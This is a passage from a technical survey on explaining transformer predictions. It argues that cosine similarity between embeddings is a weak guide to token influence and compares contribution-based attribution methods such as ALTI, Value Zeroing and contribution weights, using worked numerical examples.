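The main objection to similarity scores is that they measure what a final vector resembles, which can differ from what produced it. A second objection is that cosine similarity depends partly on properties of the embeddings that are unrelated to the text or the prediction.

### Two errors in a three-word text

Suppose a model reads "film not good" and uses the input embeddings (1, 0, 0) for "film", (0, 1, 0) for "not" and (0, 0, 1) for "good". Its summary vector is

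h = 0.5 × film + s × good

where s is −1 if "not" is in the text and +1 otherwise. The sentiment logit is the third coordinate of h, so a negative value means a negative review. For the full text, h is (0.5, 0, −1) and the logit is −1. The length of h is about 1.118, and each embedding has length 1, so each cosine is the matching coordinate of h divided by 1.118.

Deleting "film" leaves h = (0, 0, −1), with the same logit. Deleting "not" gives (0.5, 0, 1) and a logit of 1. Deleting "good" gives (0.5, 0, 0) and a logit of 0.

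| Word | Summary-to-token score | Absolute value of the score | Size of the change in the logit after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0 |
| not | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| good | −0.894 | 0.894 | 1 |

The word "film" has the highest score but no effect. Half of its embedding is present in the summary vector, in a coordinate that the head doesn't use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from hidden vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

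The opposite error occurs with "not", which has the largest effect but a score of zero. The word changes the sign of "good" and adds nothing of its own to the summary vector.

Taking absolute values correctly moves "good" above "film", but it puts "not" last. No other function of the cosine can fix this. Suppose the text also contains "the", whose embedding lies along a fourth coordinate that the model ignores. Both "the" and "not" have a cosine of 0 with the summary vector, so any function of the cosine gives them the same score, even though deleting "not" reverses the prediction and deleting "the" has no effect.

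The other scores have similar problems. If the layers leave each word's own vector unchanged, all three same-position scores are 1. The head readings are 0 for "film", 0 for "not" and 1 for "good", so the head reading is right about "film" but still wrong about "not". In a trained model, context mixing may put information about the reversal into the vector at "not", and the head reading could then reflect it.

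This example shows that the influence assumption can fail, but not how often it does. A more general result gives reason to expect words to act together in a transformer. An additive model gives each token a fixed weight and sums the weights. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot behave this way, except in trivial cases such as a constant output. If a text consists only of the word "good", each added "good" changes an additive model's output by that word's weight. The transformer's output stays the same, because attention weights sum to one and attention therefore takes an average of identical vectors. The proof leaves out position embeddings, but Leemann and colleagues report that including them does not affect their findings on practical models.

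They conclude that one score per token is not enough and propose two, one for a token's independent effect and one for its weight when it combines with other tokens. Their criticism also applies to LIME, SHAP and single deletions. In "film not good", deleting "not" raises the logit by 2 and deleting "good" raises it by 1, but deleting both raises it by 1 rather than by the sum of 3. Even so, deleting a token correctly measures the effect of that deletion, which cosine similarity does not.

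A cosine can also be a poor guide to whether two vectors contain the same information. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compared three final-layer vectors for each sentence: the CLS vector, the average of the token vectors, and the vector of one random token. In Electra, an encoder similar to BERT, the CLS vector was almost perpendicular to the other two, but simple classifiers did about equally well with the CLS vector and the average on tests of word forms, syntax and meaning. A system that had learned to detect sentence structure from one kind of vector could also detect it from another. In a multilingual RoBERTa, the CLS vector and the average were close together but gave very different results on some tasks.

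Nastase and Merlo's findings weaken the argument that the CLS vector should resemble the tokens it draws on, since a vector can apparently encode a sentence's content and still be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of its tokens. The evidence is indirect, because they compared final vectors with each other and did not fine-tune the models for a task, which is the step Abbasi and colleagues expect to create the resemblance.

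### Shared offsets

If vectors share a large offset from the origin, their cosines are high even when what remains after subtracting the offset points in different directions. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting their common part, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

Researchers call a set of vectors anisotropic if they point in some directions more than others, and often measure this by the average cosine between pairs of vectors. The average should be near zero if the vectors have no shared offset. *PromptBERT* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) reports this average for the input embeddings of three encoders, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) reports it for those of six more recent language models.

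| Model | Average cosine between two input embeddings | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, lower-case version | 0.44 | Jiang and colleagues |
| BERT, version with capitals | 0.15 | Jiang and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | Jiang and colleagues |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | Shravan |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | Shravan |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | Shravan |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | Shravan |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | Shravan |
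| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | Shravan |

In the lower-case version of BERT, two arbitrary tokens have an average cosine of 0.44. In the largest models, the average is close to zero. *Representational Capacity* finds the same division across dozens of models. The averages are typically between 0.1 and 0.9 in one group, mostly smaller tied models, and close to zero in the other. Tying does not fully explain the division, because a few tied models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, are in the second group.

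Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, trace the offset to Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models. Each training step moves the correct next token's output vector towards the final hidden vector and moves all other tokens' output vectors away from it in proportion to their predicted probabilities. With plain gradient descent, these movements add up to zero, so the average vector stays in place. But Adam scales each movement according to how large that vector's recent gradients have been. This enlarges the steps for rare tokens, so the movements no longer cancel and all the output vectors drift together.

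In models of 125 to 760 million parameters trained with Adam, the mean embedding vector was 63% to 82% as long as a typical embedding. Changing Adam to scale all tokens' updates equally reduced this to 3% or less, and raised the correlation between the embeddings' cosines and human ratings of word similarity from 0.03–0.16 to 0.55–0.58. This suggests that a shared offset can remove most of the information about meaning from a cosine, although the change to Adam may have improved the embeddings in other ways.

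The drift begins with the output vectors, so an untied model can have input embeddings with almost no offset. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise describes the drift as a problem of output embeddings rather than input embeddings. But the plain scores also use a final vector, which can have its own offset. RoBERTa's input embeddings have almost no offset, yet when Jiang and colleagues averaged its final-layer vectors over each of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, they found a mean cosine of 0.96 between sentences.

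If m is the average final vector and d is what is particular to one text, then

h · e_i = m · e_i + d · e_i

The first term is the same in every text that contains the token. If m is much longer than d, a word's score depends more on the word's angle to m than on the text. This is probably why the uninformative tokens in the experiments by Nie and colleagues scored so well until they reduced the shared direction.

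### Frequency, word pieces and capital letters

Embeddings also differ in systematic ways that have little to do with meaning. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of BERT and RoBERTa in two dimensions, frequent tokens clustered together and rare ones were spread out. Tokens that begin a word lay in a different region from subwords, which continue a word. In the models that distinguish capitals, capitalised tokens had their own region. A review that opens with "Dull" and one that ends with "dull" may contain the same evidence, but the two tokens have different embeddings and can get different scores.

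These biases are separate from a shared offset. RoBERTa's average cosine similarity is 0.02, yet its embeddings show the same regions. Subtracting one average vector from every embedding in the vocabulary leaves the distances between the regions unchanged.

To test whether the biases matter, Jiang and colleagues averaged the input embeddings of each sentence and compared the cosines between these averages with human ratings of sentence similarity. They then repeated this without the most frequent tokens, subwords, capitalised tokens and punctuation. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the rank correlation rose from 56.9 to 66.1 for the cased version of BERT and from 55.9 to 67.6 for RoBERTa. Leaving out "the" and commas would improve most word averages even if their embeddings were unbiased, which may explain part of the gain, so the plots are more direct evidence of bias.

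Shravan found a related pattern in the nearest neighbours of words in six current models, after subtracting the average embedding. The five nearest neighbours of "run" in DeepSeek-V3 were all forms of "run" with different capitalisation, spacing or punctuation, and none was "runs", "running" or "runner". In the word families that gave the cleanest comparison, about two-thirds of the top five neighbours were such variants. So if a model's final vector points towards "run", the input token "Run" may score high and "running" low, even though both supply much the same evidence.

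### Identical outputs with different cosines

If two models give the same output for every text, deleting a word has the same effect in both, so a score that measures this effect should not differ between them. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues start from a similar principle in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*: a measure of similarity between representations should not change under transformations that leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Cosine similarity often does change under such transformations.

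Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that the cosine between learned vectors can change while a model's predictions stay the same. They studied recommendation systems that predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Suppose a user has the vector (3, 2) and two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The dot products are 5 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Now multiply the first coordinate of every item by 10 and divide that of every user by 10. The user becomes (0.3, 2) and the items become (10, 1) and (10, −1). The dot products are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.98. Training on the dot products alone does not favor either version.

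*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the argument to neural networks. An invertible linear map can change the coordinates of a hidden vector without losing information, and later weights can undo the map. Most such maps change the cosines between vectors. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) explains that only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve all of them.

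A transformer allows fewer changes of coordinates than a recommendation system. Its skip connections make e_i and h_i the start and end of one running sum, called the residual stream, so any change of coordinates has to apply to the whole stream. If R is a rotation and every layer's weights change to match, the new embedding and final vector are Re_i and Rh_i. Their lengths and dot product stay the same, so the score does too. Stretching one coordinate would change the score, but it would also change the lengths by which the normalisation steps divide, and later weights cannot generally undo that. The change-of-basis argument alone is therefore weak against a cosine computed within the residual stream.

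The argument is much stronger if the model has a separately learned projection between the last layer and the head, and the score uses the projected vector. The model can then rotate that vector and adjust the head to match, without changing the input embeddings. In the three-word example, suppose the projection swaps the first and third coordinates and the head reads the first coordinate instead of the third. The summary vector becomes (−1, 0, 0.5) and the logit is still −1, but the two words have swapped scores, with "film" now at −0.894 and "good" at 0.447.

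BERT's standard classifier has such a step, a dense layer that transforms the CLS vector. The layer also applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, which rules out most rotations but still permits a swap like this one. Using the CLS vector from before the dense layer avoids the problem.

BERT and GPT-2 add learned position vectors to the token embeddings, which allows another way to change the embeddings without changing a classifier's output for any text. Adding a vector c to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves each sum unchanged, so the layers receive exactly the same input. If c is (0, 0, −2) in the three-word example, the embeddings become (1, 0, −2), (0, 1, −2) and (0, 0, −1). The summary vector is still (0.5, 0, −1), but the scores for "film", "not" and "good" change from 0.447, 0 and −0.894 to 1, 0.8 and 0.894.

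Comparing h_i with the sum of the token and position vectors would remove this ambiguity. The ambiguity does not arise in models such as Llama, which encode position inside the attention step.

### The ICML 2026 result on label vectors

A language model's output table has one vector for each possible next token, and an image classifier's has one for each kind of object. *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026) proves that the cosine between two of these label vectors gives no information about the probabilities the model assigns. Nielsen and Grivas presented the result at an interpretability workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Nielsen had published the main theorem in March in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (2026).

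The theorem says that for any softmax classifier and any two of its label vectors, another model exists that assigns the same probabilities for every input but has a cosine of 1 or −1 between the two vectors. To construct it, add the same vector c to every label vector u. Each logit becomes

h · (u + c) = h · u + h · c

The extra term is the same for all labels, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities do not change. The cosine between two vectors can change, however. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (−0.5, −0.5) to both gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of −1. Adding (1, −2) instead gives (2, −2) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 1.

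Subtracting the average label vector removes this ambiguity, but Nielsen shows that two labels with a low cosine can still both be likely for the same input. Suppose three labels have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), whose average is zero. For the final vector (5, 5), the logits are 5, 5 and −10, so the first two labels each get a probability of almost one half even though their vectors are perpendicular. Giving all label vectors the same length doesn't prevent this either.

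Nielsen and Grivas show that in a sigmoid classifier, which decides separately whether each label applies, the cosines between all pairs of label vectors determine which combinations of labels are possible. In a softmax classifier, the possible rankings of the labels depend instead on the cosines between all *differences* of label vectors, such as u_1 − u_2 and u_1 − u_3.

The theorem compares label vectors with each other, whereas the plain scores compare a final vector with an input embedding, so the theorem alone does not refute them. In an untied model, adding c to the output table changes neither the final vectors nor the input embeddings, so the plain scores stay the same. In a tied model, the same addition also changes the input embeddings. This would normally alter what the layers compute, but learned position vectors can cancel the change. The theorem's construction therefore applies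 to the plain scores in a model like GPT-2, which is tied and has learned position vectors, but not in an untied model like Llama 3, where the comparability assumption faces a different problem.

### Tied and untied tables

In the untied models that Lopardo and colleagues measured, a token's input and output vectors were nearly perpendicular on average. Learning a map between the input and output embedding tables before taking the cosine only partly corrects for this. In the untied OLMo model, the best rotation raised the average cosine between a token's two vectors from 0.012 to 0.440, and the best linear map raised it to 0.574. The tables are therefore related, but no linear map will make them match.

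Tying the input and output tables is the most direct way to remove the mismatch, but Lopardo and colleagues find that the shared table is shaped mainly by its output role. They compared a tied OLMo model with an untied one. After they fitted the best linear map in each case, the tied table had an average cosine of 0.719 with the untied model's output table and 0.525 with its input table. Early in training, the gradients from the output were much larger than those from the input. Increasing the input gradients reduced the bias toward the output, which supports the gradient imbalance as its cause.

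Sharing one table between input and output embeddings (tying) also did not make the model's final output easier to predict from its input embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues trained a separate linear translator for each layer to predict that output from the layer's vectors. At the input, the remaining error was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The two models were trained on different versions of the data, so tying may not account for the whole gap. Still, the result goes against the idea that a shared table makes input embeddings and final vectors easy to compare.

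Tying helps even less for classifiers. BERT ties its embedding table to the head that predicts missing words. A film-review classifier replaces that head with a new one for the labels "positive" and "negative", so nothing links the logit for "negative" to the cosine between the CLS vector and the embedding of "dull".

### Centring, normalising and ranking

Defenders of the cosine can reasonably reply that shared offsets can be subtracted. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) cites a 2021 study by Biś and colleagues in which removing the average vector left representations almost evenly spread in all directions. For the plain scores, this means subtracting the average input embedding from e_i and the average final vector from h_i, since the two offsets can differ. Centring the embeddings also removes the ambiguity from position vectors.

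Centring the embeddings does not remove the differences between frequent and rare tokens or between capitalised and lower-case ones, and Shravan's spelling variants appeared in embeddings that were already centred. It also does not correct the assumption that similarity shows influence. In the three-word example, subtracting the average embedding, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), changes the scores for "film", "not" and "good" to 0.730, 0.183 and −0.913, but "film" still ranks first and the order stays the same.

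*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues, in reply to Steck and colleagues, that the fault lies in training vectors on dot products and then comparing their angles. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, stretching a coordinate is no longer allowed because it would change the lengths. The proof misses some special cases. For example, the unit vectors (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) can become (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5), which still have length 1 but have a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0. Such exceptions should be rare with thousands of varied vectors.

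This defence works for systems that train with normalised vectors, including many that produce text embeddings for search. It does little to support explanations of ordinary language models, which do not normally train their input embeddings this way, and Bouhsine concedes that normalising the vectors afterwards does not correct the angles. His conclusion is also compatible with Nielsen's, because normalised training can make the cosine between two labels well defined, but that cosine may still fail to indicate their probabilities.

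The last reply is that an explanation only needs to rank the words within one text. It does not matter whether 0.8 is a high score in general if "dull" scores above "film". A ranking therefore does not need a common scale across models, which is the subject of *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026). The monotone calibration that paper proposes could make values easier to interpret, but it would not affect the ranking because a monotone function cannot change the order of the values.

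However, offsets can change the order. Suppose the summary vector is (10, 1) and two words have the embeddings (10, −0.5) and (10, 3). Their cosines with the summary vector are 0.989 and 0.982, so the first word ranks higher, but only because its embedding is closer to the shared direction. Subtracting the common part, (10, 0), from all three vectors changes the cosines to −1 and 1, which reverses the order. Comparing ranks is safer after centring, but in "film not good" the order is wrong with or without an offset. Correcting it requires information about how each word changed the summary vector, which neither e_i nor h contains.

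## The view that similarity works once it is tied to each token's contribution

Several methods still use distance or cosine similarity, but apply it to vectors that reflect each token's contribution. ALTI, Value Zeroing and contribution weights compare vectors inside the layers, where attention mixes the tokens. Decoding layer saliency combines similarity with gradients, and PLEX trains a network to align similarity with LIME and SHAP scores.

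### Splitting an attention block by token

An attention block adds up material from many positions, so its output splits into one part per token. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, build ALTI on this split, which they take from Kobayashi and colleagues. The output of the block at position i is

y_i = Σ_j T_i(x_j) + bias terms

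where x_j is the vector at position j as it enters the layer. The transformed vector T_i(x_j) is what the block adds to position i from position j, after the attention weights, the matrices W_V and W_O, and the scaling by layer normalisation. For j = i it also includes x_i itself, which arrives through the skip connection.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured a token's contribution by the length of its transformed vector. ALTI uses the Manhattan distance between that vector and the output, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates:

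d_ij = ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖₁

c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ij) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ik)

Here ‖y_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in y_i. The closer a transformed vector is to the output, the larger its contribution, and the contributions to each position sum to one.

For example, suppose the output at CLS is (4, 2), the sum of (1, 2) from CLS itself, (5, 0) from "dull" and (−2, 0) from "film". The absolute values in the output sum to 6. The distances are 3 for CLS, 3 for "dull" and 8 for "film", so the numerators are 3, 3 and 0 and the contributions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

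ALTI then multiplies the matrices of contributions from all L layers:

R = C^L · C^(L−1) · … · C^1

Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, the vector at CLS draws 0.8 from CLS and 0.2 from "dull", and the vector at "dull" draws 0.7 from "dull" and 0.3 from "film". In the second, the vector at CLS draws 0.5 from its own position and 0.5 from the position of "dull". The score of "dull" is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45, and the score of "film" is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. ALTI does not need the position assumption because the score of "film" counts what it contributed through the position of "dull".

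Measuring similarity to each token's contribution does not need the comparability assumption either, because it compares a sum with its own terms. A raw input embedding is not one of these terms. If W_V and W_O together swap two coordinates, a token with the vector (1, 0) contributes a vector along (0, 1), which is perpendicular to its own. A raw embedding also has the same direction however much attention the token receives. Ferrando and colleagues add that hidden vectors are highly anisotropic, while transformed vectors are more spread out, especially in the first layers.

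In removal tests, ALTI did better than every other method tested. With BERT on SST-2, removing the tokens that ALTI ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.317, compared with 0.223 for integrated gradients. On the longer IMDB reviews, the drops were 0.308 and 0.214. Over all the models and datasets tested, ALTI's average advantage over integrated gradients was 58%.

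Another comparison by Ferrando and colleagues tests similarity more directly, because it changes only the measure of contribution and keeps the transformed vectors and the multiplication of layers. With BERT on SST-2, the length of the transformed vector gave a drop of 0.134, while its Euclidean distance to the output gave 0.300. On IMDB the figures were 0.148 and 0.286. Closeness to the output was much more informative than length, at least when the vector being compared was what the token actually added to the output. Manhattan distance usually improved the results further. Ferrando and colleagues chose it because a few coordinates of hidden vectors have extremely large values, which Euclidean distance squares.

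ALTI needs one forward pass, but it also computes a transformed vector for every pair of positions in every layer. For a 30-token text in BERT, that is 900 vectors in each of 12 layers. ALTI leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which could erase the information from "film" while ALTI still counts it. It also leaves out the classifier, so for a review that praises the acting and criticises the plot, it gives the same ranking whether the question is why the model predicted "negative" or why it did not predict "positive".

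### Zeroing a token's value vector

Value Zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, covers the feed-forward block too. It uses the fact that attention handles two matters separately. A query vector from position i and a key vector from position j determine the attention weight a_ij, while the material that moves is the value vector, x_j W_V. The method sets the value vector of token j to zero in every head, leaves the queries and keys alone, and computes the rest of the layer as usual. The score is the cosine distance between the old and new outputs at position i:

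C_ij = 1 − cos(output at i without the value of j, original output at i)

This cosine compares two outputs of the same layer at the same position, which differ only because of the intervention. Unlike the plain scores, it therefore measures the intervention's effect. If zeroing "dull" doesn't change the direction of the vector at CLS, "dull" scores 0, however similar its embedding is to that vector.

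Tying similarity to each token's contribution also makes the choice of distance less important. Mohebbi and colleagues repeated their experiments with Euclidean distance and rank correlation, and with vectors normalised to reduce the influence of extreme coordinates, and found the same pattern of results. They suggest this is because they compare each token's vector with another version of itself rather than with other tokens' vectors.

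Deleting the token from the layer's input would change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights. Zeroing only the token's value vector avoids this, so the score isolates what the token passes on. This is still an artificial change, and Abbasi and colleagues warn that Value Zeroing may share some of the problems of other methods that alter the input.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested their Value Zeroing scores on 4,276 BLiMP sentences, using half for fine-tuning and half for evaluation. They hid the word to be predicted and replaced each remaining token in turn with a blank to see how much the probability of the correct form fell. They compared these drops with each method's scores, which they had combined across layers in the same way as ALTI. For the fine-tuned BERT model, the rank correlation was 0.31 for Value Zeroing, 0.19 for ALTI and −0.07 for raw attention weights. Before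 fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.26, 0.17 and −0.10.

Value Zeroing was the best of the methods, but its correlation of 0.31 is weak. This may be partly because only one word matters much in these sentences, so the ranking of the others is partly noise. In one example, the model had to choose between "were" and "is" in "The pictures of some hat … scaring Marcus". Value Zeroing gave "pictures" the highest score, and blanking that word lowered the probability of the correct verb by 0.99. Gradient methods tended to highlight "hat".

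The distance shows that a token changed a hidden vector, but not that the prediction depends on the change. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi therefore paired Value Zeroing with a test of that dependence in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024). They used short biographies with several words that reveal a person's gender and had BERT and GPT-2 predict the last pronoun. Value Zeroing indicated that BERT's vector for the pronoun depended mainly on the first of these words and GPT-2's on the last. They then replaced each word's value vector with one from a version of the text about a person of the opposite gender, and measured how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. The results agreed with Value Zeroing for both models.

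This supports using Value Zeroing when the vector is mainly used for one piece of information, such as the gender of a pronoun. But a CLS vector may contain a review's topic or style as well as its sentiment, and a sentiment classifier can ignore both.

Evidence from translation is harder to interpret. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, fed importance scores from large translation models into the attention mechanism of a smaller one. The smaller model improved most with scores from Value Zeroing, raw attention, and a method that multiplies gradients by a layer's activations. But this test may favour scores that look like attention weights, because the smaller model received them through its attention mechanism. Raw attention did well here but very badly in the blanking test, which adds to this suspicion.

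Value Zeroing loses most of the computational savings that made similarity attractive. Measuring every token in every layer takes about as much computation as running the whole model once per token, as does deleting each token in turn. However, Value Zeroing also shows how tokens mix in each layer, which deletion does not.

### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone return to vectors from a single forward pass, but use a projection in place of ALTI's distance. Let v_j be the value vector of token j after multiplication by W_O, and let o_i be the output of attention at position i, before the skip connection. The contribution weight is

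c_ij = (o_i · a_ij v_j) / ‖o_i‖² = a_ij × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, v_j)

The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the token's vector relative to the output, and the cosine between that vector and the output. The token weights sum to one, but some can be negative. With several heads, o_i combines the outputs of all of them, so a token in a head that barely affects the layer gets a small weight.

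In the earlier example, let the output of attention be (4, 2), the sum of (1, 2) from CLS, (5, 0) from "dull" and (−2, 0) from "film". The dot products of these vectors with the output are 8, 20 and −8. Dividing by 20, the squared length of the output, gives contribution weights of 0.4, 1.0 and −0.4. ALTI gave "film" a contribution of 0, the same as a token that added nothing. Yet without the vector from "film", the output would be (6, 2). Cunningham and Muça Cirone criticise ALTI's distance because it cannot separate tokens that reinforce the output from tokens that oppose it.

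To see how much each factor matters, they fitted contribution weights in Llama 3.1 8B using one factor or a product of two. The table gives the share of the variance that each fit explains on educational web text. It separates the first token from the rest because that token attracts a large share of attention in most texts, regardless of the token's meaning.

| Factors | First token | All later tokens |
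|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative length | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention weight × relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For later tokens, the cosine alone explains almost none of the contribution weight, but multiplying the attention weight by the cosine raises the explained share from 0.449 to 0.834. A vector can point in exactly the same direction as the output and still contribute almost nothing if its attention weight is close to zero. Plain similarity scores contain no equivalent of the attention weight, so they can rate such a vector highly. These figures describe only what makes up a contribution weight, and only a removal test can show whether that weight indicates importance.

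Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran removal tests on Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They compared the absolute value of the contribution weight with the attention weight alone and with two versions that multiply attention by length. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, they measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. In all four models and at every removal rate, removing the vectors with the highest contribution weights did the most damage, and removing those with the lowest did the least. Adding the cosine produced the largest single improvement. The ranking was broadly the same on the educational web text. Llama 3.1 8B also kept its original accuracy on question-answering and reasoning tasks at higher removal rates when they used contribution weights to choose what to discard.

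The main tests did not remove tokens that, like the first one, attract attention regardless of their meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received 71% of the attention on average, but its average contribution weight was only 0.142. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed such tokens to be removed, ranking by attention made the models collapse immediately, while ranking by contribution weight caused a smoother decline. The first token's small contribution still matters, though. Its value vector tends to point against those of the other tokens, and perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. This supports counting opposing contributions, which ALTI sets to zero.

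The removal tests did not include ALTI, Value Zeroing or gradients, so these results don't show that contribution weights are better than those methods. The tests also rank and remove vectors separately in each layer. A vector that matters at position 12 in layer 20 may contain information from many other words. Contribution weights need no comparability assumption, but crediting the input word at position 12 still requires the position assumption unless one also traces the mixing through the earlier layers. Calculating the weights takes little extra computation because the forward pass already produces everything in the formula.

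### From the layers to the prediction

The earlier example "film not good" shows what all three methods miss. Suppose a single attention block produces the summary vector (0.5, 0, −1). The word "film" adds (0.5, 0, 0), "good" adds (0, 0, −1), and "not" adds nothing but changes which head attends to "good", which makes its sign negative. Leaving out the skip connection and normalisation, the scores are:

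| Word | Plain summary-to-token score | ALTI | Value Zeroing | Contribution weight | Size of the change in the logit after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.447 | 0.333 | 0.106 | 0.2 | 0 |
| not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| good | −0.894 | 0.667 | 0.553 | 0.8 | 1 |

All three methods correctly rank "good" above "film". They still give "film" some credit because they stop before the head that doesn't use its coordinate. They give "not" no credit because they hold the attention weights fixed, and "not" acts only through those weights. In a deeper model, "not" would probably also pass information to the position of "good" in an early layer, which Value Zeroing and ALTI could both detect directly.

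Extending the split to the output can solve the problem with "film". *DecompX* (2023) carries a separate vector for each token through every layer and the classification head, which gives each token a share of each logit. ALTI-Logit, a successor to ALTI for decoders, splits the logit of the predicted word into contributions from the attention and feed-forward blocks. It then traces only the attention part back to the input tokens.

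*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares ALTI-Logit with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the logit among each layer's inputs, working backwards through the network. ALTI-Logit and standard LRP treat attention weights as constants. A variant called AttnLRP also passes credit back to the queries and keys, so it could in principle credit a word like "not". The test used about 29,000 sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. The table gives the average of one divided by the subject's rank, so a method that always ranked the subject first would score 1.

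| Method | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.808 | 0.623 |
| LRP | 0.706 | 0.533 |
| AttnLRP | 0.634 | 0.814 |
| Gradient | 0.551 | 0.366 |
| Random | 0.360 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP was clearly the best method on the Llama model, but on GPT-2 it did worse than both methods that treat attention weights as fixed. The larger models in each family showed the same reversal, which Arras and colleagues could not explain. Tracing attention weights therefore does not reliably improve results, and a good result for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 is little reason to trust it on Llama. The test also assumes that the model used the grammatical subject to choose the verb, which is likely but not certain when it chooses the right one.

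### Decoding hidden layers into input tokens

In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, Hou and Castanon (2023) weight a form of similarity by each position's estimated effect on the prediction. They first calculate a gradient score, g_i, for each position i at a chosen layer by multiplying each coordinate of the hidden vector by the gradient of the class logit with respect to that coordinate and summing the products. This score estimates how much the vector at position i supports the predicted class.

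A hidden vector may no longer represent the token at its position, so they use the model's original head for predicting missing words to find out which tokens it resembles. The head turns each hidden vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and they keep only the tokens that occur in the text. The score of token t is

score of t = max(0, Σ_i P_i(t) g_i)

where P_i(t) is the probability that the head gives to t at position i. For example, suppose one position has a gradient score of 2, with probabilities of 0.6 for "dull" and 0.1 for "film". Another has a gradient score of 0.5, with probabilities of 0.2 for "dull" and 0.7 for "film". Then "dull" scores 1.3 and "film" scores 0.55.

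The method drops the position assumption but replaces the comparability assumption with a similar one. The head was trained on the last layer of the general model, but Hou and Castanon apply it to middle layers of a fine-tuned classifier. They argue that all layers share one space and that fine-tuning changes the weights very little.

The method still relies partly on the influence assumption, because the gradient shows that a hidden vector matters to the class, but the head shows only which tokens the vector resembles, not which ones influenced it. If "dull" produces a vector that the head maps to "boring", the formula discards the probability assigned to "boring" because that word is not in the text. The formula also gives one score to each distinct token, so the "good" in "not good" gets the same score as another "good" later in the review.

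Hou and Castanon tested the method on RoBERTa in two ways. One reveals the highest-scoring tokens in a fully masked text, so accuracy should rise quickly. The other hides them in the full text, so accuracy should fall quickly. They summarised each accuracy curve by the area under it, so higher is better for revealing and lower is better for hiding. On SST-2, decoding layer 7 gave 0.867 for revealing and 0.609 for hiding. Gradient scores taken at the same model's embeddings gave 0.797 and 0.713, and random order gave 0.748 and 0.770.

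On AG News, where the classifier assigns news articles to four topics, decoding layer 6 scored 0.895 at revealing and 0.739 at hiding, where lower is better. A method based on Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates, was slightly better at revealing, with 0.905, and far better at hiding, with 0.567. But that method needs many runs of the model, while decoding a layer needs one forward and one backward pass.

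The comparison on SST-2 changes both the layer and the way of assigning scores to tokens, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of decoding. The best layers were 5 to 8 of 12 on SST-2, but 6, 8 and 9 on AG News. A user would have to find a suitable layer with removal tests, and these results give no reason to expect it to be the final layer.

### Training similarity to match measured effects

Rahulamathavan and colleagues found that the similarity between the CLS vector and each word's vector was insufficient by itself, so their method, PLEX, corrects it. They measured similarity as Euclidean distance in all 12 layers of a BERT classifier, and word vectors generally moved closer to the CLS vector in the later layers. Because they compared hidden vectors with each other, even the uncorrected version did not need to assume that hidden vectors and input embeddings are comparable.

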